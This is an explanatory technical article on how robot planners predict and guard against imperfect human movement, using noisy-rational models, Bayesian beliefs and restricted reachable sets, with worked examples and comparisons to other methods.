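# Planning safely around people with an imperfect model: when guarding against slightly suboptimal human actions is worth the lost efficiency

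## What does a planner trade when it guards against human error?

In robotics and decision theory, planning around people means choosing a machine's movements when the best choice depends on what the people nearby choose to do. To plan, the machine needs a *human model*, a rule that gives the probability of each human action in each situation, given what the person wants. The rule can be a short formula or a trained network. For example, *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) draws possible future paths from a diffusion model, a neural network that generates random samples resembling its training data, here recorded pedestrian tracks.

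No human model is exact, so the planner (the software that picks the robot's movements) needs a policy for actions the model rates as unlikely. Preparing for them makes nearly every trip a little less efficient, because the robot slows down or detours for things that mostly do not happen. Ignoring them avoids those delays but may lead to a collision when somebody takes one of those actions.

Too much caution is also a failure. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, observed that cars that treat people as obstacles to stay clear of never get to merge onto the highway, or get stuck at four-way stops. Roboticists who work on crowds describe a "freezing robot problem", in which, past some level of crowding, the planner finds every way forward unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and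 Murphey, 2024) notes that performance suffers well before the robot stops. It cites one experiment in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot froze only at 0.55. For road traffic, *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) still calls the balance between safety and efficiency an unresolved problem.

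### A robot, a person and two goals

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) introduced a small example that shows most of what matters in this trade, and *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) developed it further. A person walks across a room at about 0.6 metres per second and controls only the direction of the walk. The human model allows for two goals, A and B, such as two doorways. A wheeled robot, no faster than the person, has to reach a spot behind the person's starting point, so the two must pass each other. The robot can see where the person is but can't directly observe which goal they have in mind.

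The planner therefore keeps a *belief*, its current probabilities over what the person wants, and updates it by Bayes' rule: multiply the belief in each goal by the probability of the observed step given that goal, then rescale so that the results sum to one. For this the planner needs the probability of a step given a goal. The most common way to supply it is the *noisy-rational model*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more probable:

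P(u) ∝ exp(βQ(u))

Here u is an action and Q(u) is its value to the person. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the model favours the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best one. For walking, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a very simple value, which is minus the sum of the step's length and the distance then remaining to the goal. Value is therefore in metres, and a bad step makes the whole walk longer.

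Put the person at the origin, goal A three metres ahead and four to the left, and goal B three ahead and four to the right, so that each is five metres away. Let the person choose once a second among three headings (a simplification, to keep the arithmetic short), and set β = 2. The model then gives these figures:

| Step of 0.6 m | Whole walk if the goal is A | Probability if A | Whole walk if the goal is B | Probability if B |
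|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A | 5.00 m | 0.558 | 5.80 m | 0.113 |
| Straight ahead | 5.26 m | 0.329 | 5.26 m | 0.329 |
| Towards B | 5.80 m | 0.113 | 5.00 m | 0.558 |

Suppose the belief starts at 0.5 for each goal and the person steps towards A. The new belief in A is 0.558 × 0.5 divided by (0.558 × 0.5 + 0.113 × 0.5), which is 0.83. A second step towards A raises it to 0.96. A first step straight ahead would have left it at 0.5, since that step is equally probable under both goals.

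*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for using an exponential, including Luce's axiom that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The derivation most relevant to human error comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). They start from a person who falls short of the best available value by a fixed amount on average, then find the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes nothing else about that person. This gives the noisy-rational model, with exactly one β for each average shortfall and a smaller β for a larger shortfall. In the table, β = 2 describes somebody who wastes about 18 centimetres of walking per choice, compared with 35 for somebody who chooses among the three headings at random.

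The noisy-rational model treats human errors as random, so it fails to capture consistent ones, such as those of a person who always cuts the same corner or always drifts left. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) criticises the model for this but acknowledges that it is still widely used.

### Three stances

Now the robot has to plan, and it can take one of three attitudes to the person's future.

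The planner can rely on the *most likely prediction*, the single future or goal with the highest probability. After the person takes one step towards A, the planner assumes they will walk straight there and routes the robot through the other half of the room. This is quick and works well as long as the person goes to A.

At the other extreme, the robot can stay out of the *full reachable set*, which is every position the person could physically get to within the planning horizon. For a person moving at 0.6 metres per second, this is a disc whose radius grows by 0.6 metres each second, so it is 3.6 metres across after three seconds and 4.8 metres after four. The person's past actions don't shrink the disc, because the calculation doesn't use goals or beliefs. In a room of ordinary size, the disc soon blocks every way past the person.

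A middle option is to use the human model only to rule actions out. The planner collects the actions whose probability reaches an *action threshold* δ into a *plausible set* and treats them all alike. It then keeps the robot out of the *restricted reachable set*, which contains every position the person could reach by plausible actions. With δ = 0.2, the planner guards against all three headings before the person moves, because averaging over the two goals gives each a probability of about a third. After one step towards A, the chance of a turn towards B is 0.19, so the planner stops guarding against that heading. (A full calculation must also track how the belief would change along each imagined path.) Yang and colleagues make much the same distinction for cars, between the controls that are physically possible for a driver and the smaller set the driver is likely to use, but they learn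 the smaller set from the driver's recent accelerations, without modelling goals.

A planner can also keep the probabilities throughout the prediction. A *Bayesian predictor* computes the full distribution of the person's future positions and treats any position with a probability above a *state cutoff* κ as occupied. It can behave quite differently from the restricted reachable set because probabilities multiply along a path. Bansal and colleagues note that a run of moderately likely actions leads to states that are very unlikely overall. The Bayesian predictor may discard these states, which the restricted reachable set keeps.

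### What counts as safe, and as efficient

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines safety broadly as protecting people, other robots and their surroundings, and distinguishes it from comfort, the absence of annoyance and stress. In studies of prediction, safety usually means only that the robot does not hit the person. Efficiency refers to how much time and distance the robot's own task takes.

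Fisac and colleagues combine efficiency and safety in one constrained problem, where the planner finds the most efficient trajectory whose probability of collision stays below a chosen limit. For their small quadcopter, the limit was 1 percent. They acknowledge that a person who might go almost anywhere leaves such a robot little room to operate, and that even "absolute safety" would be absolute only according to the model. The 1 percent limit also applies only to the modelled person, so the true risk could be anything if the real person behaves differently.

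Bajcsy measures the predictions before any robot acts on them. A prediction is accurate at a given moment if the predicted set contains the person's true future positions over the whole horizon. *Conservatism* generally means what a planner gives up to guard against actions that mostly do not happen. Bajcsy measures it as the percentage of the full reachable set's volume that the predicted set takes up. The full reachable set always scores 100 percent on both measures. Accuracy stands in for safety and conservatism for lost efficiency, but both do so imperfectly. A missed position does no harm if the robot was never going there, and a large predicted set doesn't reduce efficiency if it lies out of the robot's way.

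### Three ways for the model to be wrong

If the human model were right, a Bayesian predictor with a sensible cutoff would be enough, and there would be little reason to treat an action with probability 0.3 the same as one with probability 0.6. The argument for the plausible set depends on *misspecification*, where the model either cannot represent the true behaviour or gives it a badly wrong probability. Bajcsy tests three kinds of misspecification.

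One is a wrong level of optimality. The person is going to A, as modelled, but wanders more, or less, than the fixed β allows. (Her own model lets the person take any heading and spreads the probability in a bell curve around the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees; the width of the curve does the work of β.)

The person may also have a goal that the model leaves out. Suppose they walk to a chair three metres straight ahead, exactly midway between the doorways. Each step is equally probable under A and under B, so the belief stays at one half for the entire walk and doesn't reveal that both hypotheses are false. Under either goal, the five steps together have a probability of about one in 500. Other paths can end near the same spot, so the final position is somewhat more probable, but a cutoff of 1 percent might well discard it. Each step, though, has a probability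 of at least 0.25, so the restricted reachable set with δ = 0.2 contains the whole walk.

The remaining kind is an unmodelled obstacle, which causes the most trouble for a planner that learns as it goes. Suppose the person is heading for B but steps around something missing from the robot's map, such as spilled coffee, and the detour happens to point towards A. The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it can only move probability among the explanations in its model, and "B, but avoiding a puddle" is not one of them. Its belief in A therefore climbs sharply while the person is still on the way to B, and more data makes the prediction worse for as long as the detour lasts.

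### Two meanings of "slightly suboptimal"

Bajcsy says the restricted reachable set safeguards against "slightly suboptimal actions" that are still likely enough under the model. The phrase can mean actions whose probability is low but not negligible, which δ measures, or actions that are only slightly less valuable to the person than the best one, whatever their probability. The natural measure for the second meaning is a *utility tolerance* ε, the most an action's value can fall below the best action's while the action still counts as slightly suboptimal.

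Under the noisy-rational model the two are interchangeable. Divide the probability of an action by that of the best action. The scaling constant cancels, leaving

P(u) / P(best) = exp(−β[Q(best) − Q(u)])

Now require P(u) ≥ δ, take logarithms and rearrange:

P(u) ≥ δ exactly when Q(best) − Q(u) ≤ (1/β) ln(P(best)/δ)

The right-hand side is the utility tolerance. It equals half the natural logarithm of 10, or about 1.15, when β = 2, P(best) = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. In the walking example, where value is in metres, the planner would guard against any step that lengthens the person's walk by up to 1.15 metres. For a person who is certainly heading for A, the table gives P(best) = 0.558. A threshold of δ = 0.2 then gives a tolerance of 0.51 metres, which includes the step straight ahead (0.26 metres lost) and excludes the step towards B (0.80 metres lost).

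Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) take a similar approach to badly specified objectives in *Expectation Alignment*. Instead of assuming that a person has an optimal plan in mind, they assume only that the plan's value meets a minimum, set where the noisy-rational probability reaches a chosen level.

The conversion from threshold to tolerance depends on β. If β falls from 2 to 1 in the table, the same threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.81 metres, just enough to allow the step towards B again. The conversion also depends on how finely the designer divides up the actions. If each heading is split into ten narrower ones, every probability falls roughly tenfold while the values hardly change, so a fixed δ that was sensible before may now exclude every action, even the best. A tolerance set in metres avoids this problem. Finally, the conversion holds for only one goal at a time. Bajcsy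 applies the threshold to a probability averaged over goals, which does not come from a single value function. The averaged test guarantees only that any action that passes it reaches δ under at least one goal, and so lies within tolerance for at least one goal the person might have.

The link is useful because game theorists use the other measure. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who sees it and responds. The leader prepares for the worst among all responses that leave the follower less than a set amount of utility short of their best response. They argue that this requires much less prior knowledge than "quantal response" models, which include the noisy-rational model, because the leader doesn't need probabilities for the follower's mistakes. The approach applies whether the follower misjudged the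 leader's strategy, failed to find the best reply, or wants something different from what the leader assumed, as with a robot whose model omits the chair.

So a robot with an action threshold and a leader with a utility tolerance can be guarding against the same set of actions, and results about how much efficiency one loses by guarding are relevant to the other. Both sets also depend on the modelled values, so if the model treats a detour around the coffee as a metre of wasted walking when for the person it is the only sensible route, δ and ε are both wrong.

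## How can a planner guard against plausible actions without assuming the worst?

The restricted reachable set comes from Bansal and colleagues, who call it the belief-augmented forward reachable set. Bajcsy's thesis contains a later, fuller version. The planner guards against every sequence of plausible actions, much as a worst-case planner guards against everything a person could physically do.

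The calculation runs as follows:

1. Average the model's action probabilities over the possible goals, weighting each goal by the current belief in it.
2. Keep every action whose average probability (or probability density) is at least δ. These actions form the plausible set.
3. Let an imagined person take each of these actions. Work out where the person ends up and what the robot would then believe, had it watched.
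4. Repeat this from every resulting combination of position and belief, up to the planning horizon.
5. Drop the beliefs and keep the positions. This gives the restricted reachable set for each future moment.
6. Find an efficient route that stays out of the set, follow it briefly, observe what the person really does, update the belief and start again.

### Which headings count as plausible

The pedestrian in Bajcsy's model can take any heading on a circle, so the probability of any exact heading is zero. The model therefore uses probability density, measured per radian (about 57 degrees). The density follows a bell curve centered on the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation σ of π/4, or 45 degrees.

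Suppose the robot is certain of the goal. The peak of the curve is 1/(σ√(2π)), about 0.51 per radian, and at an angle θ away from the goal the density is

p(θ) = 0.51 × exp(−θ²/2σ²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for θ gives the widest heading that still counts as plausible:

θ_max = σ √(2 ln(0.51/δ))

| δ (per radian) | Plausible headings | Chance that a step is plausible | Walking wasted by the worst plausible step |
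|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | within 61° of the goal | 83% | 0.31 m |
| 0.1 | within 81° | 93% | 0.51 m |
| 0.02 | within 114° | 99% | 0.85 m |

(The last column assumes a step of 0.6 metres and a distant goal, so that a step at angle θ wastes 0.6 × (1 − cos θ) metres.)

Cutting δ by a factor of ten less than doubles the angle, because δ enters only through a logarithm, but the extra angle can still matter a lot. At δ = 0.2 or 0.1, every plausible heading has a forward component. Since the modelled person never slows down, the prediction doesn't cover someone who stops to check a phone. At δ = 0.02, some plausible headings point backwards, so the modelled person can stay roughly in place by zigzagging, and the prediction covers a real person who stops.

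A density threshold also depends on the units. The same bell curve peaks at only 0.0089 per degree, so a programmer who switched from radians to degrees and left δ at 0.2 would rule out every heading. A threshold of 0.2 can also rule out every heading when the units are correct. The density must average 1/(2π), or about 0.159 per radian, around the full circle. If the model includes four equally likely goals in four directions, the density averaged over those goals is close to 0.159 at every heading, and none reaches 0.2. The planner would then guard against nothing, even though the person's goal is most uncertain in this case. Any threshold below 0.159 avoids this, since at least one heading must have a density at or above the average. Bansal and colleagues describe 0.2 as relatively high, and Bajcsy's tests use 0.02. A later section covers how to choose δ from data.

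### Why the belief has to move with the person

The planner needs to work out the plausible set again for each future step, taking into account the steps the person would already have taken. Bajcsy explains that computing the set once from the robot's current belief and reusing it is simpler but wrong, because it amounts to modelling a person who picks a new goal at random before each step. Somebody who has just stepped towards A is probably going to A and will probably continue.

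In the three-heading example from the previous section, one step towards A was enough for the planner to rule out a turn towards B. If the planner never updated its belief, that turn would stay plausible at every step, and the planner would have to prepare for a person who turns towards A, then B, then A again.

A planner that freezes its belief can also miss plausible futures. Suppose the bell-curve model has δ = 0.1 and the goals are 53 degrees to the left and right, as in the room with two doorways, but far enough away that their directions stay fixed. The robot starts with a belief of 0.9 in A, the goal on the left. Heading directly for B has an average density of 0.08, below δ, so a planner with a frozen belief never considers it. Drifting 20 degrees to the right of straight ahead has a density of 0.16 and is plausible. Seeing that drift would raise the robot's belief in B from 0.10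 to 0.24, and heading directly for B would then have a density of 0.15. The restricted reachable set therefore includes drifting right and then heading directly for B only if the calculation updates the belief along the way. Bajcsy observes the same effect in her predictions, which spread towards the less likely goal because moving away from the favoured one remains likely enough.

Bansal and colleagues therefore treat the belief as part of the state, alongside the person's position. With two goals a single extra number is enough, since the belief in B is one minus the belief in A. The joint state is z = (x, y, b), where b is the belief in A. Its last component changes according to

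db/dt = γ(b⁺ − b) + k(b)

Here b⁺ is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after observing the person's current action, and γ is how often observations arrive. Bajcsy derives the γ term by assuming that one observation arrives at a random moment in each interval of T seconds. In a short time dt, the chance of an observation is dt/T, so on average the belief moves that fraction of the distance to b⁺, which gives γ = 1/T. This averaging makes the belief change continuously, so a differential equation can describe it, whereas a real belief jumps with each observation.

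The term k(b) accounts for people who change their goals. It is zero for a person with a fixed goal. Bajcsy also considers a person who, at each step, keeps the current goal with probability α and otherwise draws one from a known distribution. Then k(b) pulls the belief back towards that distribution, so the robot never becomes certain. The frozen belief is the extreme case of this model, where α = 0 and the distribution is the robot's starting belief. It would suit a person who chose a new goal at every step.

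### How the set grows

A computer can't follow every path through a continuous range of headings one by one. Bansal and colleagues instead use *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a technique from control theory that tracks only the boundary of the set. It represents the set by a function V(τ, z) that is negative inside, positive outside and zero on the boundary, where τ is the time into the future. At τ = 0 the set is a small ball around the person's current position and the robot's current belief. From then on V obeys

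∂V/∂τ + max ∇V · f(z, u) = 0

where f(z, u) is the rate at which position and belief change when the person takes action u, and the maximum is over the actions that are plausible in state z.

The gradient ∇V points outwards from the boundary, so ∇V · f measures how fast an action pushes the boundary out. Taking the maximum picks the plausible action that does this fastest at each point. If every heading is allowed, the boundary moves out at walking speed in every direction, and the equation gives the full reachable set, an expanding disc. The restricted set comes from the same equation with fewer allowed actions, so existing software can compute it. Bansal and colleagues use the Level Set Toolbox.

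When the goal is certain and distant, and δ = 0.2, the front of the set moves towards the goal at 0.6 metres per second. The rear moves forward at 0.29 metres per second, because even a person who constantly zigzags at 61 degrees makes that much progress. After three seconds the set is a slice of the disc with about a fifth of its area. The slice lies between 0.9 and 1.8 metres ahead of where the person started, so the robot can pass behind the person.

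The solution also contains beliefs, which don't matter for collisions. The planner therefore projects the solution onto positions, keeping each position that appears with any belief. The result includes every position that at least one sequence of plausible actions can reach.

In Bajcsy's experiments, the robot then plans a smooth six-second path that avoids, at each moment, the set of positions the person could occupy at that moment. The path may cross ground that the person could occupy at other times. The robot follows only the beginning of the path before it measures the person's position again and replans, so the set also reflects what the person has actually done.

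### What the method guarantees

Bansal and colleagues show that the restricted reachable set contains every position the person can reach through actions with a true probability of at least δ, provided that each of these actions also has an average probability of at least δ under the robot's belief. The robot's probabilities don't otherwise need to be accurate, and the person's true goal doesn't have to be in the model. The set can therefore cover a person walking to the unmodelled chair between the doorways.

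This guarantee covers only sequences of plausible actions, so it doesn't give a probability of avoiding a collision. In the heading example with δ = 0.1, about 7 percent of steps are implausible even when the model is exactly right. If a person makes five independent choices, the chance that at least one is implausible is 31 percent. Many people who make an implausible choice will still end up inside the set, because plausible paths lead to the same places, but the guarantee no longer applies to them.

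The condition on the belief is also harder to meet than it looks, because averaging over goals can lower an action's probability. Suppose δ is still 0.1 and the person is going to A, but the robot's belief is even. For headings on the side of A away from B, the hypothesis of B contributes almost nothing, so the average is about half what it would be if the robot were certain of A. Headings on that side now pass only up to 61 degrees from A instead of 81, and the condition fails. A weaker statement holds without any condition: an action always passes if its probability under the true goal is at least δ divided by the belief in that goal. A designer who wants to cover every goal with a belief of at least 0.1 could therefore use a tenth of the threshold that is right for a known goal.

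Bansal and colleagues state the condition for the belief at the moment of prediction, but it must hold throughout the walk, because the plausible set at each later step depends on the belief at that step. Suppose the person is going to B and the robot initially assigns the goals equal probability. To get around some spilled coffee, the person heads 28 degrees to the left of straight ahead. Under goal B this heading has a density of 0.1, so it is just plausible for a planner with δ = 0.1. After two such observations, the belief in B has dropped to 0.05, and the average density of turning directly towards B is 0.055. The planner now rules out that turn, although it is the most likely action for a person going to B.

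With δ = 0.02 this can't happen. Even somebody who is certainly going to A has a density of 0.03 for heading towards B, so no belief can exclude that heading. This helps explain why Bansal and colleagues find that the starting belief matters little when δ is low. At δ = 0 the restricted set covers the same positions as a Bayesian predictor that keeps every state with a nonzero probability. Under a bell curve, which never reaches zero, this is the full reachable set.

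Another way to deal with the dilution is to apply the threshold to goals instead of actions. The "belief-space safety filter" from *Deception Game* (2023) gives each hypothesis about the other person its own set of possible actions. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes how the filter combines the sets of all hypotheses whose belief is above a cutoff. If a hypothesis falls below the cutoff, the filter drops all of its actions except those that a remaining hypothesis also allows. A belief spread evenly across the hypotheses doesn't narrow the set. The filter's guarantee needs a similar condition, which Hu calls the Inference Hypothesis: at every moment, the person's action must belong to at least one hypothesis still above the cutoff.

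In Hu's simulations, a self-driving car met a pedestrian whose behaviour came from adversarial training and included misleading the car about the pedestrian's intentions. The pedestrian acted outside the inferred set in 475 of 20,000 runs, and 338 of those (71 percent) ended unsafely, compared with 100 of the other runs (about 0.5 percent). Few real pedestrians try to deceive a car in order to cause a collision, so they should act outside the set less often, but these figures suggest that a planner relying on the set has little protection when they do.

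### Computing cost

Bajcsy reports that the amount of computation grows linearly with the planning horizon but exponentially with the number of values the person's hidden parameter can take, which here is the number of goals. The software solves the equation on a grid, and each extra goal adds a dimension. With 100 grid points per dimension, the grid for a person on a floor with two possible goals has a million points (two dimensions for position and one for belief). A third goal raises this to 100 million. Hu puts the practical limit for grid methods at seven dimensions, which would allow at most six goals for a pedestrian whose only physical state is position. For a car, speed and direction use up some of those dimensions.

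Both versions of the work also present the method as an approximation to full probabilistic prediction that needs less computation. Bansal and colleagues describe the reduction as significant, and Bajcsy compares the restricted set with a Bayesian predictor for people who may change goals. That predictor goes through every possible sequence of goals, so its computation grows exponentially with the horizon, and she found it impractical beyond 1.8 seconds. But a Bayesian predictor can avoid going through every sequence, because in her model the next step depends only on the current position and goal. A program can store one probability for each combination of position and goal and update them all once per time step. The computation then grows linearly with the horizon and at most with the square of the number of goals. The case for the restricted set therefore rests on its robustness to a wrong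 model, since with many goals it needs more computation than this Bayesian predictor.

Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) uses one such method, DeepReach, which trains a network to output V for any state and time. Training penalises the network for violating the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen points, so nobody has to supply correct values of V in advance. Paudel and Borquez explain that memory and training time then depend mainly on how complicated V is, and much less on the number of dimensions. However, the approximation may be wrong in places. Hu notes that learned safety filters of this kind have no guarantees, and uses a separate statistical test on thousands of simulated runs to bound how often one fails.

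A planner can also do the slow computation in advance. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) sorts human driving into six modes, such as turning left, and gives each mode its own limits on the driver's actions. The planner computes the dangerous states for each mode beforehand, and the car looks up the right solution as its prediction of the other driver changes. This is fast, but the stored solutions don't account for how the car's belief about the driver would change along each path it considers.

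### Other ways to bound what people do

The Hamilton-Jacobi equation requires a set of permitted actions for each state, however that set is chosen. Applying a threshold to the average density is one of several ways to choose it.

The designer can **fix the probability mass** by asking for the smallest set of headings that contains, say, 90 percent of the probability. In Bajcsy's model, when the robot knows the goal, this set is every heading within 74 degrees of the goal's direction. The rule gives the same answer in degrees and radians, and the set is never empty. With a known goal, each density threshold corresponds to some percentage, as the table above shows, but the two rules give different results when the person becomes less predictable. If the standard deviation doubles from 45 to 90 degrees, the set for δ = 0.2 only grows from 61 to 62 degrees on either side, so it contains about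 half of the person's steps instead of 83 percent. A set with a fixed percentage would have to widen. But with a belief of 0.95 in A, a 90 percent set can still leave out the direction of B altogether.

A planner can guard against the most likely actions plus a margin. In *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, Shih (2019) starts from a model that gives a probability for each of a short list of steering commands. At every future step, the method takes the range spanned by the few most likely commands and widens it by a margin. Larger margins give larger reachable sets, each containing the smaller ones. Shih labels each set with the percentage of recorded human trajectories that stay entirely inside it. In a simulated collision-avoidance task with eight participants, the sets captured between 75 and 100 percent of trajectories. These percentages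 are measured from human behavior, unlike the 83 percent for δ = 0.2, which depends on the bell curve being accurate.

**Utility tolerance.** In the heading example, a tolerance of 0.31 metres per step gives the same set as δ = 0.2. Because the tolerance applies to each step, the restricted reachable set includes someone who wastes 0.31 metres every second, or 3.1 metres in ten seconds. The follower in Gan and colleagues' game instead has one allowance for the entire response. To limit a pedestrian in the same way, the planner would have to track how much of the allowance the person had used, which adds a dimension to the grid.

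A planner can use recorded trajectories instead of a model of individual actions. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) takes many recordings of people driving in similar circumstances, lines them up at a common starting point, and looks for the smallest area that contains a chosen share of the trajectories. An optimiser uses a yes-or-no variable for each recording to choose which ones to leave out so that the band around the rest is as narrow as possible.

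They tried this on 1,000 simulated lane changes by ten drivers and tested the resulting bands on a separate validation sample. For drivers staying in their lane, the band around every recorded trajectory contained 98 percent of the validation trajectories and took up 36 percent of the area the car could have reached at its current speed. The band around 90 percent of the recordings took up 28 percent of that area but contained only 72 percent of the validation trajectories, so the share of recordings used to build a band can be a poor estimate of the share of new trajectories it will contain. For lane changes, even the band around every recording contained only 84 percent of the validation trajectories, and it took up 89 percent of the reachable area.

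Driggs-Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs recordings sorted into the right kinds of behaviour, each with a single typical pattern. They also note that minimising the area tends to remove the trajectories with the most extreme steering first. Those may be the trajectories a planner most needs to keep to avoid collisions. The planner identifies the type of behaviour and then uses the set for that type, so the belief doesn't change with each imagined action as it does in step 3.

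**Assumptions about emergencies.** All of these constructions restrict what people are assumed to do in ordinary circumstances. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) leave ordinary behaviour almost unrestricted and instead make assumptions about what people do when an accident threatens. They assume that a driver puts avoiding a collision above everything else and allows for the robot possibly taking a known backup action, such as gradually braking. They also assume that a driver who can no longer be sure of staying safe takes some action from a known backup set. In their experiments, this set contains braking at half strength or more while steering up to 18 degrees either way.

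The robot uses these assumptions to check each move before making it. It goes ahead only if it could make the move and then brake, with both vehicles stopping without a collision whatever the other driver does within the backup set. Otherwise it brakes immediately. Because the robot starts from a standstill and never makes a move that fails the check, it always has a safe way to stop as long as the assumptions hold. Inala and colleagues call this "safety modulo fault". Since the robot assumes the other driver will brake if necessary, it can enter an intersection that a worst-case planner would stay out of. The pedestrian in Bajcsy's model, by comparison, ignores the robot.

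Inala and colleagues tested their method on merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic. They made the backup assumptions as bold as they could without causing collisions with simulated people, so the perfect safety record in those simulations partly reflects the tuning. They then asked 18 people to drive the other car with a keyboard, and told them to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. The robot was still much faster than one with a conventional hand-designed planner, but it now had some unsafe runs, somewhat more than the conventional planner had. Inala and colleagues suggest more cautious settings, tuned to data from real drivers.

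## How does this compare with trusting the most likely prediction when the model is wrong?

A planner that trusts its model of the human can plan around only the most likely prediction, or it can use a Bayesian predictor, which keeps every future position whose probability exceeds the state cutoff κ. Both methods work well if the model is right. If the model is wrong, they share one weakness, and the Bayesian predictor has a second.

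### One future or many

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes car planners that consider only the most probable path of each nearby vehicle. Engineers have adopted these planners widely because they are simple and fast, and rely on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. According to *CoPlanner* (2025), the car has no fallback when the other driver does something else, and its plan can flip back and forth as the most likely prediction changes.

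In the room with two doorways, one step towards A raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.83. A planner that uses only the most likely prediction then ignores B. A Bayesian predictor still gives B a probability of 0.17, so positions on the way to B can stay in the predicted set if κ is low enough. The Bayesian predictor therefore accounts for uncertainty among the goals in its model, which a single prediction doesn't.

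How well the planner copes with a wrong model depends on the quality of the probabilities it uses. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compares two predictors feeding the same planner. In one scene near an intersection, one predictor's probabilities were badly calibrated (they did not match how often things happen), and it missed that a trailing vehicle might turn right. The planner then produced a jerky path that did not account for that risk. With the better calibrated predictor, the planner avoided the places where the turning vehicle was likely to be.

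Oversimplifying the distribution of predictions can leave a probabilistic planner with no acceptable path, as well as lead it into a collision. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) tested planners on recorded city traffic. Summarising another vehicle's possible futures as one bell curve left every planner without an acceptable path, while using a mixture of several curves gave every planner a path with a risk below the 5 percent limit. For one of the planners, the risk was 0.045 percent in one scene and 0.334 percent in another.

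### The least bad wrong hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how a belief behaves in the long run when none of the model's hypotheses is true. The belief would settle on the true value if the model were correct, but with an incorrect model it ends up confined to a set that may contain more than one value, and Berk gives an example in which it never settles within that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that, under certain conditions, the belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the true distribution does. A robot can therefore become sure of a wrong goal because that goal predicts the person's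 steps better than the other goals in its model.

This can happen within a few steps. In Bajcsy's bell-curve model, with the doorways far away at 53 degrees to the left (A) and right (B), a heading θ degrees to the left of straight ahead changes the odds by a factor of

p(θ | A) / p(θ | B) = exp[((θ + 53)² − (θ − 53)²) / (2 × 45²)] ≈ exp(0.052 θ)

If a person walks to an exit that the model leaves out, 10 degrees to the left of straight ahead, each observation multiplies the odds of A by about 1.7. The belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.93 after five observations and passes 0.99 after ten, although the person's heading stays 43 degrees away from A. This happens because the rule only compares A with B, and the steps fit B even worse than they fit A.

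If the exit is exactly straight ahead, A and B are equally bad guesses. The robot's belief stays at one half if the person walks there in a perfectly straight line. But if the person wanders around that line as much as the model allows, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees, the belief swings at random, the kind of instability Berk described. After ten observations, there is about a 54 percent chance that the robot assigns at least 99 percent probability to one of the two wrong goals, and further wandering can swing the belief to the other. A planner using the most likely prediction would then keep switching which half of the room it uses.

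The theorems are about unlimited data from unchanging behaviour, so they don't strictly cover a person's short detour around spilled coffee. But the arithmetic is the same, and a few steps are enough to mislead a robot that has to pass the person within seconds.

Bouzidi and colleagues also test contingency planning, which avoids relying on a single prediction. The planner prepares a plan for each predicted future but starts them all with the same moves, so that it can wait to see which future applies. This keeps the robot from choosing the wrong doorway too early, but it doesn't protect anyone walking to the unmodelled exit, because none of the plans accounts for that.

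The restricted reachable set depends on the same belief, so errors in the belief affect it too, but the belief can be much less accurate. It only has to give the person's true action a density above the action threshold δ. Even if the robot is completely certain of A, it assigns a density of 0.32 per radian to the heading of the person walking to the unmodelled exit. That is above both a threshold of 0.02 and the relatively high threshold of 0.2, so the false certainty does no harm in this case.

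### Plausible steps, improbable paths

A Bayesian predictor can also fail when its belief is reasonable, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, which is also what made the walk to the unmodelled chair so improbable. Five steps with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. With κ = 0.01, the predictor discards a position that only this path reaches, although each step would pass a threshold of δ = 0.1.

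However, κ applies to positions, and several paths can lead to the same one. Say the model gives each of three headings a probability of 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over others. A person who takes one heading twice, another twice and the third once ends up in the same place whatever the order. The 30 possible orders give that position a probability of about 7 percent, well above the cutoff. Five steps with the same heading lead to a place that no other combination reaches, so its probability is only 0.24 percent.

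The Bayesian predictor therefore covers people whose errors vary but tends to leave out those who keep making the same error. An unmodelled goal produces this repeated error. Someone walking to the unmodelled exit seems to the robot to make the same moderate mistake at every step.

The spread of the predictions also depends heavily on how long each error lasts in the model. Bajcsy computes some of her two-second predictions in 18 time steps. A standard predictor of this type draws a new heading at every step, here nine times a second, so most of the deviations cancel. For a person whose goal in the model is A, the predicted position after two seconds then has a standard deviation of about 17 centimetres perpendicular to the line to A. If the model drew a new heading once a second, the standard deviation would be about 50 centimetres.

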